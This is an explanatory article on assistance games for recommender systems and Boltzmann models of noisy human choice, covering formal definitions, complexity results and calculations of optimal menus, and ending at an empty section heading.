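# Assistance games for recommendation and models of human error

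## How an assistance game works when the assistant can only recommend

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and an AI system, called the assistant, share a goal that only the person knows. Both receive the same reward, so the assistant cannot gain by making the person worse off. The assistant starts out uncertain about what earns the reward and has to learn this from what the person does. The model comes from research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want.

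In most of the standard examples, the assistant acts on the world itself, by making coffee or stacking blocks. Many deployed systems, most obviously recommender systems, can only choose what a person sees, leaving the person to act. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes recommender systems as ranking huge numbers of items to determine what each user sees on social media feeds, video platforms, news aggregators and online stores. Much of the paper concerns systems with a poor objective, such as early recommenders, which often aimed for clicks and so favoured attention-grabbing titles over good content. An assistance game assumes that the assistant has the right objective from the start, so the remaining question is what it should show.

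In a simple example, a video service has one viewer, who wants either to learn something tonight or to unwind. A documentary is worth 10 to a viewer who wants to learn and 4 to one who wants to unwind, and for a comedy the values are reversed. The assistant's reward equals the value the viewer gets from the evening. The assistant does not know what the viewer wants tonight, but it estimates from past evenings that the probability of wanting to learn is 0.6. It can decide which films appear on the screen, in what order and with what description, but only the viewer can start one.

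### The formal game

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, give a general definition, which allows each player to see only part of the situation. The game has these ingredients:

- a set of states s, which describe the world at a given moment (what is in the catalogue, what the viewer has already watched);
- a set of actions a for the person and a set of actions m for the assistant;
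- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a, m), the probability of the next state s′ given the current state and both actions;
- a set Θ of possible preference parameters θ, of which one is the true one, and only the person observes it (here, the mood);
- a reward function R(s, a, m; θ), which both players share;
- a set of possible observations for each player, and a rule giving the probability of each pair of observations after each step;
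- a prior P₀(s₀, θ), the probability of each starting state and preference parameter before play begins;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

A policy is a rule that maps everything a player has observed and done so far to the next action, or to a probability for each possible action. The value of a pair of policies is the expected sum of γᵗR over all steps t, taken over the prior and chance events during play. Because this expectation includes θ, a high value requires the assistant to do well on average across the preferences the person might have.

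### Where the model came from

Fern and Tadepalli (2010) introduced the hidden-goal Markov decision process, and *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) developed it at length. A Markov decision process is a model of step-by-step choice in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the hidden-goal version, the assistant sees the world and the person's actions but not the person's goal. The person follows a given policy that, in the 2014 definition, "need not be optimal in any sense".

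The same work contains a close precursor to recommendation, a helper-action model in which the assistant makes an offer before each of the person's moves. The person takes an offer that suits their goal, gaining a bonus of 1, and ignores any other offer without penalty. One of the 2014 test domains was a desktop tool that guessed which folder a user was heading for and offered shortcuts to it. The model makes the strong assumptions that the person is competent without help, always detects and uses a helpful offer, and is never harmed by a bad one. Under these assumptions, a recommendation can be useless but not harmful. The assumptions no longer hold if the person sometimes takes a bad offer.

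Fern and colleagues model the person as part of the environment. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead makes the person a player who also picks a policy, and who may therefore act so as to teach the assistant. The name refers to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers someone's reward function from their behaviour by assuming that the behaviour is optimal or nearly so.

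The alternative to an assistance game is to learn the reward first and maximise it afterwards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example to show how this separation can lead to a worse result. A person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. A robot watches, and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ, which is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ = 0.49, a person who maximises the value of their own turn makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects such behaviour concludes that the person prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. Had the person made one of each, worth 1.00, the robot would have made 50 of each, worth 50. The person would have lost 0.02 on their own turn and gained 4.1 on the robot's. The person therefore does better by departing from the "expert" behaviour that the robot assumes, and in the optimal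 solution makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92.

Later authors credit Shah and colleagues' *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) with showing that an assistant in an assistance game can satisfy preferences better than ordinary reward learning does. *AssistanceZero* (2025) draws a similar contrast with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training language models on people's ratings. It says that an assistance game explicitly accounts for the back-and-forth with the user and for uncertainty about the user's goal. In the video service, reward learning would mean surveying the viewer's tastes, fixing a score for every film and showing the top scores from then on. An assistant in an assistance game keeps learning about the viewer's tastes while it recommends films, so it has to weigh how well each menu serves the viewer tonight against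 how much evidence the menu yields about θ.

### What changes when the assistant can only recommend

The restriction to recommendations is easy to write into the definition. Split the state s into a world part w and a display part d, where d is whatever is on the screen. The assistant moves first and the person second, an order that Emmons and colleagues' game allows. Then require the following:

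- the assistant's action m (a menu, an ordering, a description or a proposal) changes d and nothing else;
- the next world state depends on w and the person's choice a, but not on m;
- the reward is R(w, a; θ), again without m;
- the person chooses something on display, or an outside option such as switching off.

The third condition is a simplification, because a viewer may find long menus tiresome to read. A more careful model would subtract that burden from R.

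An assistant that can only recommend cannot act directly on its estimate of θ. In the office-supply game, the robot uses its estimate to make 90 staples itself. The video assistant may have an equally good estimate and put the comedy at the top of the screen, but the viewer may still pick the documentary or go to bed. The assistant therefore has to predict what the viewer will do with a given display, as well as estimate what is best for the viewer. It uses its model of the viewer both to infer θ from past choices and to predict the next choice, so an error in the model can distort both the inference and the prediction.

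An assistant that can only recommend still controls what the person can pick and what they know when picking. A description changes only what the viewer knows about the films, while a menu changes which films they can choose. A menu with one film and no outside option amounts to direct action, because the viewer has nothing left to decide. With an outside option, it becomes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and if the viewer can also search for other films, a menu is closer to a description. How much being limited to recommendations weakens the assistant therefore depends a good deal on what the person can do when they dislike everything on display.

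The restriction also limits what the assistant can learn. A click on the documentary is evidence that the viewer preferred it to the other films on the menu, but it doesn't directly show whether they would have preferred it to a film the assistant left off.

### Optimal policy pairs and best responses

An optimal policy pair is a policy for the person and a policy for the assistant that together earn the highest expected reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe it as the best the two can do if they coordinate perfectly before the person learns θ. A best response is one player's best policy when the other player's policy is fixed. In an optimal pair, each policy is a best response to the other, but a best response to an arbitrary policy need not belong to any optimal pair.

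In an optimal pair for the video service, the assistant displays both films and the viewer picks the one that fits the mood, so the evening is worth 10 whatever the order on the screen. Order does matter if the viewer is fixed as someone who takes the top film out of habit half the time and chooses well otherwise. With the documentary on top, the expected value is half of 10 plus half of 7.6 (the documentary's average worth, given the 0.6 chance of a learning mood), which comes to 8.8. With the comedy on top, it is 8.2. The assistant's best response is therefore to put the documentary first, and the order matters only because this viewer makes mistakes.

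A model of human error therefore enters through the best response. The search for an optimal pair covers every policy the person could follow, so the optimal pair cannot include one that loses reward through mistakes. To work out how an assistant should treat someone who makes mistakes, one has to specify the mistakes as a fixed policy and optimise the assistant against it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that much existing work on inferring rewards already fits this pattern. The "noisy experts" in that work follow one such fixed policy, choosing each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value (Boltzmann choice).

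Neither notion is fully satisfactory. Using an optimal pair requires someone to program both players, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality". There may also be several optimal pairs that rely on different conventions. If a viewer opens a trailer to mean "more like this" but the assistant interprets it as idle curiosity, both do worse than if they had shared either convention.

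An assistant that plays a best response to the person's policy doesn't need to agree on a strategy with them, but its help is only as good as its model of that policy. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) reports simulations in which the person is still learning which options are good. An assistant with the correct model of that learning improved results for all four of the suboptimal learning strategies tested. An assistant that assumed the person was noisily optimal, and so ignored the learning, could leave them worse off than having no assistant. People also change their behavior in response to the assistant. In the office-supply example, the robot's best response to an expert gives the person a reason to stop acting like an expert. A viewer who knows that their clicks affect later recommendations has a similar reason to change what they click.

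### How hard the games are to solve

Emmons and colleagues note that finding an optimal policy pair is NEXP-hard in general, because their game is equivalent to a two-player decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, the general model of a team whose members each observe part of the state. NEXP is the class of problems solvable in exponential time by a machine that could guess correctly at every step. Because the problem is NEXP-hard, no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time.

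The game is easier to solve when θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it then reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem with one decision-maker and some hidden facts. The number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ, and the assistant can act optimally by tracking only the current state and its probabilities for θ. However, at each step the single decision-maker must choose a complete rule for the person, with one action for every possible θ. With five actions and ten values of θ, there are 5¹⁰ rules, nearly ten million. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by using the fact that the person has full information. Their method also drops the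 requirement that the person be rational, which makes it useful for modeling human error in the game.

The assistant's problem is still hard in the worst case when the person's policy is fixed. Fern and colleagues prove that their hidden-goal problem is PSPACE-complete (among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory) even when the world contains no chance. The corresponding problem for ordinary POMDPs without chance is only NP-complete. The hidden-goal problem is harder because the person's random behaviour can stand in for a random world. They call the games used in this proof "quite pathological", since the person's actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. In the helper-action model, by contrast, a simple policy that looks one step ahead loses at most the entropy of the goal distribution relative to an assistant that knows the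 goal. For eight equally likely folders, that entropy is 3 bits.

None of these worst cases is specific to recommendation, and a game with one evening and two films is trivial to solve. But the number of possible menus grows quickly. For example, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to pick ten films from a catalogue of a thousand.

### Two results from 2026

Malik and colleagues and *AssistanceZero* offer algorithms that perform well in experiments but carry no proof that they learn to play optimally. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, supply the first efficient ones that come with a guarantee. In their version the game repeats for T rounds. In each round the person sees a preference θ and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Performance is measured by assistance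 regret, which compares the total reward earned with the total that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned in hindsight:

α × (total of the best fixed pair) − (total earned).

The factor α is needed because matching the best pair exactly is too hard. The algorithms work with α = 1 − 1/e, about 0.63, and the authors prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better factor unless RP = NP, though most researchers believe these two complexity classes are different. Regret grows roughly as T^(3/4), or as T^(1/2) if the players start with a shared codebook that links sequences of the person's actions to policies for the assistant. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average shortfall per round after 10,000 rounds is 0.1 without the codebook and 0.01 with it, measured against 63% of the best achievable total.

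The idea behind the proof is relevant to recommendation. The assistant's policy is in effect a menu of pairs, each consisting of an action the person can take and the assistant's response to it. A person with preference θ wants the best pair on the menu. Adding a pair never hurts, but it helps less the more pairs the menu already has. Functions with diminishing returns like this are called submodular, and there are good approximate methods for maximising them.

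The mathematics fits a video service better than the assumptions do. In the game, the person acts first and the assistant's response directly affects the reward, whereas a recommender acts first and the person's choice then determines the outcome. The assistant also learns the true reward after each round, while a video service records clicks and viewing time. Preferences may differ from round to round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before play begins, so the assistant can't change them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that learning has fundamental limits without that condition. The person must also follow a prescribed learning algorithm that rarely changes strategy, which is a demanding requirement for someone choosing a film.

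Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, instead look for games in which one action by the person is enough to determine θ. In their example, a person and a robot build a shape from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and two remain. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. A robot using ordinary inference assumes that a person building A always starts at the side and a person building B does so half the time. If its prior probability for A is b, seeing a block placed at the side raises it to at most 2b/(1 + b), however rational the robot assumes the person to be. With b = 1/4, this is only 0.4, so B is still more likely and the robot completes the wrong shape by putting its own block on top. Starting on top would not have helped, so the person has no way to get shape A.

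The remedy is for each player to reason about the other. A person who foresees the robot's inference will start on top when building B, which loses no reward because the order does not matter for B. A robot that expects this can treat a block at the side as a certain sign of A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a game action-separable if every goal has its own signal in this way and no signal reduces the reward. They prove that in such games a single round of this mutual reasoning produces an optimal policy pair, and that the computation takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions of each player. The resulting robot is corrigible in the sense that the person can steer it to any goal, whatever it believed at the start. The proof applies in the limit of perfect rationality and requires both players to know the prior.

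The example carries over to the video service almost unchanged. One kind of viewer wants two documentaries over a weekend, and another wants a documentary and a comedy in either order. The viewer picks the first film, and the assistant then offers a single film for the second night. Under the scheme, a viewer who wants one of each must start with the comedy, because one who starts with the documentary on a whim will be offered a second documentary. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge earlier doubts like this about robots that depend on whether the person means to teach. They reply that such a robot is at least more responsive to what the person does, which gives the person more control over the outcome. That is an advantage for viewers who know the convention, but those who pick whatever appeals to them first will sometimes steer the assistant without meaning to.

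## The Boltzmann model of noisy human choice

The usual fixed policy for a person who makes mistakes is Boltzmann choice, which economists call the multinomial logit model and machine-learning researchers call softmax. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, describes it as the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning, and Emmons and colleagues adopt it for the error-prone person in their assistance games. If a menu holds n options with values v₁ to vₙ, the person picks option i with probability

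P(i) = exp(βvᵢ) / [exp(βv₁) + … + exp(βvₙ)].

Suppose two options are worth 1 and 0, and β = 1. Their weights are e¹ ≈ 2.718 and e⁰ = 1, so the person picks the better one with probability 2.718/3.718, or 73.1%. That probability is 50% at β = 0, 88.1% at β = 2 and 99.3% at β = 5.

With only two options, A and B, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(βv_A) gives

P(A) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β(v_A − v_B))].

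This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve, applied to the gap in value. Statisticians who study paired comparisons call it the Bradley–Terry model, and developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

In the video service, a viewer in a learning mood with β = 0.5 picks the documentary (worth 10) over the comedy (worth 4) 95.3% of the time. If the assistant adds a travel film worth 7, the probabilities become 78.6% for the documentary, 17.5% for the travel film and 3.9% for the comedy. The viewer is about four and a half times as likely to make the mistake that loses 3 in value as the one that loses 6. The habitual viewer described earlier takes the top film half the time, however much worse it is than the alternatives.

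### Three derivations

The oldest derivation starts from a rule about behaviour. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same when other options join the menu. As McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, explains, this implies that each option has a weight and that the person chooses options in proportion to their weights. Luce's axiom alone doesn't fix how the weights depend on value. Pitis gets the exponential by strengthening it, so that the odds depend only on the gap in value, through some function ψ. Let A be better than B by d₁, and B better than C by d₂. The odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C, so

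ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂).

The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(βd) with β > 0, which give Boltzmann choice. The argument needs at least three options because, with two, any increasing function of the gap satisfies the axiom, and the logistic curve is just one of many candidates.

This derivation does not establish what causes the noise or whether people obey the axiom. Luce meant to model human choice, whereas Pitis proposes the axioms as a standard for how an artificial agent should choose.

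In the random utility model, each option has a total utility vᵢ + εᵢ, where εᵢ is a random noise term, and the person always picks the option with the highest total. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone used normally distributed terms in the 1920s. Boltzmann choice results if the terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−βx)). *Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014)* (2014) credits this result to Holman and Marley.

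The derivation rests on two facts about Gumbel variables. The difference between two of them follows the logistic curve, which settles the two-option case. And the largest of several is again a Gumbel variable, as the University of Chicago lecture notes *Conditional Logit Models* (2023) show (they call the distribution "Weibull", as McFadden does). The best of option i's rivals therefore behaves like a single option with value

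M = (1/β) log Σ exp(βvⱼ), summed over the rivals j.

Option i wins if it beats this combined rival, which happens with probability 1/[1 + exp(−β(vᵢ − M))]. Substituting for M gives the Boltzmann formula. McFadden also states the converse, that if the random terms are independent and identically distributed, only the Gumbel distribution yields Luce's form.

In *Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020), the random terms stand for noise in perception, noise in thinking and differences between people. McFadden points out that one person who draws a fresh utility function for each choice is formally equivalent to a population with fixed but different tastes, each member choosing once. In the population version nobody makes a mistake, because the viewer who picks the comedy has a reason that the observer can't see.

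That difference matters a great deal to an assistant because it can determine whether adding an option does harm or good. If the noise is error, the evening is worth 9.72 on average to the viewer with β = 0.5 when the menu has two films, and adding the travel film lowers this to 9.24. If the noise is real but unobserved value, with an average of zero for each film, the viewer always gets the highest total, and the evening is worth 10.10 on average with two films and 10.48 with three. The choice probabilities are identical in the two cases. Emmons and colleagues score the person's choices by the values that θ assigns, so in their games a departure from the best option counts as an error.

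A third derivation treats the noise as the result of limited effort. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, set it out as background to their work on assistants that propose edits and designs. The person has a default policy q, the probabilities with which they would act if they gave the matter no thought. Moving away from the default takes mental work, so the person picks the probabilities p that maximise

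Σ p(a)U(a) − (1/κ) × KL(p‖q).

Here U(a) is the utility of option a, and KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/q) under p. It is zero when p equals q and grows as they move apart. A larger κ makes departures cheaper. Setting the derivative to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1, gives log(p/q) = κU(a) + a constant, and therefore

p(a) ∝ q(a) × exp(κU(a)).

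If the default treats all options alike, the model reduces to Boltzmann choice with κ in place of β. As κ approaches zero, the person follows the default. For two options, the default adds a constant λ = log[q(A)/q(B)] to the log-odds of choosing A. A viewer who would play the top film 80% of the time without thinking has λ = log 4 ≈ 1.39 in favour of whichever film is on top. With κ = 0.5 and the documentary in second place, a viewer who wants to learn picks it 83.4% of the time, compared with 95.3% under an even default.

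Two related theories reach the same formula. Ortega and Braun, in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012), show that it matches a random walk in which each step brings noisy evidence for one of two options and the person decides when the evidence reaches a bound. In the rational inattention model of Matějka and McKay, the person doesn't know the values at first and gives up some utility to learn about them. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) shows that β corresponds to one divided by the utility given up per unit of information, and that prior beliefs play the role of the default. When this loss of utility falls to zero, the person always picks the best option, and prior beliefs only break ties.

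Data on choices may not settle which account is right. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) proves a general duality between random utility models and models of rational inattention, so the same choice probabilities can come from a person whose tastes shift or from one who economises on attention.

### The scale of value and β

Adding the same amount to every value leaves the Boltzmann probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels. Multiplying every value by ten and dividing β by ten also leaves them unchanged. An observer can therefore infer only the product of β and the value gaps from a person's choices. A viewer who picks the documentary 95.3% of the time has β × gap = 3, which fits either a gap of 6 with β = 0.5 or a gap of 3 with β = 1. The observer can't tell a careless person with strong preferences from a careful person with weaker ones. Pitis concludes that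 any claim about the right β is vacuous until someone fixes the scale of reward.

If β stays the same from one evening to the next, the assistant can still learn that one gap is twice another, which is often enough to choose a menu. The scale matters when the assistant has to weigh the viewer's gain against something measured in other units, such as minutes of reading or another person's welfare.

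### Red buses and blue buses

Under Luce's axiom, the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the film example, the odds of the documentary over the comedy are about 20 to 1 with or without the travel film. An assistant can therefore add or remove options without recalculating how the others compare.

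The economist Gerard Debreu objected in 1960 that the rule fails when options resemble each other. In the best-known version, a commuter takes the car half the time and a red bus half the time, so the model assigns both the same value. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical except for its colour. The formula gives each of the three options a probability of 1/3, so the share of bus journeys rises from 1/2 to 2/3. One would expect the commuter to still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time. McFadden works through the same numbers for a pony and two bicycles. In a more recent example from Pitis, a language model chooses among eleven equally good answers, ten of which paraphrase one another. Boltzmann choice picks one of the paraphrases about 91% of the time.

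In terms of random utility, the problem is the assumption that the random terms are independent. Someone who doesn't feel like taking a bus today will dislike buses of both colours. Replacing the Gumbel distribution with another doesn't help as long as the terms stay independent. McFadden argues that no formula based only on each option's average value can avoid the problem, because it cannot account for similarity between options.

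The nested logit model partly fixes this problem. It sorts the options into groups, and the person in effect picks a group and then an option within it. Let r be the sharpness of choice between groups divided by the sharpness within them. Under the formula that Pitis gives, with the car in a group of its own, the two equally good buses together get a share of 2ʳ/(1 + 2ʳ). This share is 2/3 when r = 1, where the model reduces to ordinary Boltzmann choice, falls to 53.5% when r = 0.2, and approaches one half as r goes to zero. A drawback is that somebody has to decide which options belong together.

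Pitis suggests a simple test of the axiom, fixing two options and checking whether the log-odds between them change when other options are added or removed. How badly people violate the axiom when choosing from real menus is an empirical question. A recommender's catalogue is full of near-copies, so a model that counts each one as a separate option will mispredict what a viewer picks.

### How much reward the errors cost

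Suppose two options differ in value by a gap Δ. The person picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)), and doing so costs Δ. The expected loss, compared with always choosing the better option, is therefore

L(Δ) = Δ / (1 + exp(βΔ)).

For β = 1, the formula gives these values:

| Gap Δ | Chance of picking the worse option | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.048 |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 0.189 |
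| 1 | 26.9% | 0.269 |
| 1.28 | 21.8% | 0.278 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 0.238 |
| 2.4 | 8.3% | 0.200 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.072 |
| 7 | 0.09% | 0.006 |

The average loss L is largest at a moderate gap Δ, because the person loses almost nothing by erring when the gap is tiny and hardly ever errs when it is large. Setting x = βΔ gives L = (1/β) × x/(1 + eˣ). The slope is zero where eˣ(x − 1) = 1, which gives x ≈ 1.278. At that point 1 + eˣ equals x/(x − 1), so the maximum loss is (x − 1)/β, or about 0.278/β. This is the most a Boltzmann chooser can lose on average from any pair of options.

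Emmons and colleagues calculate that a person with β = 1 who chooses between options worth 4 and 0 gets 3.928 on average, a shortfall of 0.072, which matches the table. For the viewer with β = 0.5, the average loss is largest, at 0.56, when the gap is about 2.6 points. The gap of 6 between the documentary and the comedy leads to an average loss of only 0.28.

The curve also changes from concave (bending downwards) to convex (bending upwards) at x ≈ 2.40. Its second derivative has the same sign as x × tanh(x/2) − 2, which is zero at that point. Where the curve is concave, a person does better facing two different gaps than facing their average, and where it is convex, the person does worse. With β = 1, gaps of 0.5 and 1.5 give an average expected loss of 0.231, compared with 0.269 for a gap of 1. Gaps of 3 and 5 give an average of 0.088, compared with 0.072 for a gap of 4. An assistant that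 controls how much the person knows about the options can sometimes determine whether the person faces the different gaps or their average.

The loss can be larger with more than two options. A bound in Pitis's paper, applied to a single choice, limits the loss to at most log(n)/β for n options, which is 2.3/β for ten films. Pitis also confirms that a higher β never lowers a person's expected reward when the options are held fixed.

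### Random error, ignorance and bias

A person can choose badly for reasons that have nothing to do with β. The definition that Emmons and colleagues use puts expected reward in the exponent, given everything the person has observed so far. What the person doesn't know therefore enters through the expectations, separately from the noise. Adding the default term from Zhu and colleagues' model gives, for two options,

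log-odds of A over B = β × (expected value of A − expected value of B) + λ.

Random error comes from a finite β. For example, a viewer who knows both films and wants to learn something clicks on the comedy after a tiring day, but would have clicked on the documentary on another evening.

Ignorance distorts the expected values. A viewer who doesn't know that the documentary is a re-edit of one they watched last month will reliably choose it, however large β is, and will stop choosing it once the description includes this fact.

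The parameter λ represents bias, a systematic tilt in a person's choices. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a programmer whose assistant proposes a sweeping code rewrite. The rewrite may be an improvement but hard to check, so in their model the default tilts further towards rejection the more a proposal changes. Suppose the rewrite is worth 2 more than the current code, κ = 1 and λ = −3. The programmer then accepts it only 26.9% of the time. With κ = 2 and the same λ, the programmer would accept it 73.1% of the time. Whether the rejections are mistakes depends partly on whether the effort of reviewing counts. Zhu and colleagues leave it out and score the assistant by the value of the finished work.

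If a person's errors are purely random, they will choose the better of two options more often, so with enough observations an assistant can work out which one they prefer. Ignorance and bias can lead them to choose the worse option more often, and further observations of the same kind will then make the assistant more confident in the wrong answer. For this reason, the noise model can't explain some well-known patterns in human choice. Ortega and Braun cite the Ellsberg paradox, in which people treat bets with unknown odds differently from bets with known ones. No single set of expected values fits the typical choices, so no β can reproduce them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) likewise argues that noisy rationality can't account for all the ways people fail to act optimally.

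Random error and ignorance are harder to separate than the equation suggests. Under rational inattention, a noisy choice is one made in partial ignorance, because the person stopped looking when more information was no longer worth the payoff given up to get it. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) defines this sacrifice as the payoff given up per unit of information, and notes that it may be very low when the information is well organised and easy to interpret. If so, β depends on the display as well as the person, and a clearer description of the same films would raise it. An assistant that treats β as a fixed trait of the viewer overlooks clearer descriptions as a way to help.

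## Which options to show a person who chooses noisily

A Boltzmann chooser has some chance of picking each item on the menu, so the menu's expected value is a weighted average of its items' values. This average is below the highest value whenever the menu includes a worse item. If the assistant knows θ, the best menu therefore contains only the best item. For a viewer with β = 0.5 who wants to learn something, a screen with only the documentary has an expected value of 10, compared with 9.72 for a screen with both films. The same menu is best for anyone who sometimes picks a worse item, even if their choices don't follow the Boltzmann formula.

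When the assistant is unsure of θ, it may remove the very item the person wants. Suppose the person prefers A with probability p and B otherwise, and that the preferred item is worth 1 and the other 0. A menu with only A earns p on average. With both items on the menu, the person picks the preferred one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β)), whichever it is. An optimal assistant therefore removes B when

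p > 1/(1 + exp(−β)).

The threshold is 73.1% at β = 1, 88.1% at β = 2 and 95.3% at β = 3. The assistant takes the choice away once it is more likely to guess the person's preference correctly than the person is to act on it. In the video service, a gap of 6 and β = 0.5 also give a threshold of 95.3%, so an assistant that puts the probability of a learning mood at 0.6 should show both films. The assistant also learns little about θ from a one-item menu, a drawback that this one-evening calculation doesn't include.

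The threshold changes if one preference is stronger than the other. If β is still 1 but a person who prefers B values it at 5, removing B gives a person who prefers A 0.269 more value on average and a person who prefers B 4.97 less. The assistant should then remove B only if p exceeds 94.9%.

With more items, the best menu is often somewhere between one item and all of them. Suppose the probabilities that a viewer wants each of four films are 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and that the wanted film is worth 1 and the others 0. The expected values are:

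| Films shown, most likely first | β = 0.3 | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.460 | 0.585 | 0.705 | 0.762 |
| 3 | 0.383 | 0.547 | 0.748 | 0.864 |
| 4 | 0.310 | 0.475 | 0.711 | 0.870 |

The best menu grows from one film to four as the viewer becomes more reliable. If all four films were equally likely, showing all of them would be best at any β above 0.

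### Poor alternatives and near-copies

The figures in this subsection are calculations from the formula at β = 1, not measurements of people. The starting menu has one item worth 1 and another worth 0, giving an expected value of 0.731.

Adding an item makes the expected value a weighted average of the old expected value, 0.731, and the new item's value, so any item worth less than 0.731 makes the menu worse. Adding a second item worth 0 lowers the expected value to 0.576. Adding an item worth −3 instead lowers it only to 0.682, because the person hardly ever picks it.

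Replacing an item can have the opposite effect. If an item worth −3 replaces the one worth 0, the expected value rises from 0.731 to 0.928. A mistake now loses 4 instead of 1, but its probability drops from 26.9% to 1.8%, putting the choice far past the peak of the expected-loss curve. Only replacements worth less than about −0.6 improve on the original. One worth −0.3 lowers the expected value slightly, to 0.722.

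Showing near-copies of the best item also helps, because the formula gives each copy its own weight. Three almost identical versions beside one item worth 0 give 0.891.

When θ is known, none of these menus is as good as showing the best item alone, which is worth 1. They matter when the assistant can't show a single item, for example because a rule requires every menu to have at least two. Suppose again that the person may prefer either A or B. If the probability p that they prefer A is above about 82%, the assistant does better by showing A with an item worth −3 to everyone than by showing A with B, but this gives the person no real choice. Adding near-copies of A to a menu that includes B steers the person less strongly. Showing three near-identical versions of A instead of one reduces the chance that a person who wants B will choose it from 73.1% to 47.5%.

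### Optimal paternalism

*The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (Manski and Sheshinski, 2023) studies the same trade-off for a planner who decides which options a whole population may choose from, such as a government that sets the earliest age for drawing a pension. People have stable preferences but may fail to act on them. The planner wants to maximize average utility, can compare utility between people, and can offer more options at no cost. The distribution of preferences in the population corresponds to the assistant's prior over θ.

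The loss from a policy depends on how often people pick each option, multiplied by how far that option falls short of their best one. Frequent mistakes therefore don't justify a restriction by themselves. Manski and Sheshinski complain that behavioural economists have mostly measured how often people make mistakes and seldom how much they lose by them. Their example is Tversky and Kahneman's Asian Disease experiment, in which the wording of the options strongly affected what people chose. Every option had the same expected number of deaths, so a risk-neutral person would have lost nothing by switching.

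Several of their results give conditions under which restriction helps:

- If people's choices are unrelated to their preferences, imposing the option with the highest average utility is at least as good as letting people choose.
- If people pick their best option with probability α and otherwise choose without regard to preference, free choice is better once α is large enough. In the two-item example, with lapses split evenly between the items, the assistant should remove B when p > (1 + α)/2, which is 75% for α = 0.5.
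- If people never misjudge an option's utility by more than δ, free choice comes within 2δ of the ideal. It therefore beats every one-option policy that falls more than 2δ short of the ideal.

Since a higher β never makes a Boltzmann chooser worse off on a fixed menu, one might expect the best menu to grow steadily with β, as in the table above. Manski and Sheshinski offer a counterexample. Three shops stand on a street at positions 0.5, 1 and 1.6, and three people live at −0.5, 1 and 2. Each person loses the square of the distance to the shop they pick. Calculated from these positions, the middle shop alone is best for β below about 0.16, and the first and middle shops are best up to about 0.28. From there to about 2.4, the best menu is the two outer shops, and above that it is all three. (Manski and Sheshinski report different switching points and name the first shop as best at low β, which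 does not follow from the positions they state.)

The middle shop drops out and later returns because people at either end of the street sometimes choose it by mistake, while the person who lives next to it loses only a little by going elsewhere. Without it, the remaining shops are so far apart that people at the ends seldom pick the wrong one. Removing it has the same effect as replacing a mediocre alternative with a terrible one, except that each remaining shop is somebody's favourite.

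People may also know things that the planner doesn't. A doctor who has examined a patient may have information that a clinical guideline ignores. If doctors are fully rational, the gain from letting them decide is the share of patients for whom the guideline picks the worse treatment, multiplied by the average benefit to those patients of switching to the better one. Misjudged risks reduce this gain, and can turn it into a loss, but only when they change the treatment. One American guideline recommends more than routine checks when a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer exceeds 1.7%, so a doctor who puts a 3% risk at 10% still chooses the right treatment.

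Manski and Sheshinski conclude that planners rarely know enough to find the best restriction. One of their results implies that, in the two-item example, a planner who knows only how many people prefer A and how many prefer B can't rule out any value of free choice between 0, if everyone picks the wrong item, and 1, if everyone picks the right one. The same is true for an assistant that knows p but nothing about β. Manski and Sheshinski recommend choosing policies based on what is credibly known about preferences and errors, instead of assuming a convenient model and calling the result optimal.

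### Experiments with shorter menus

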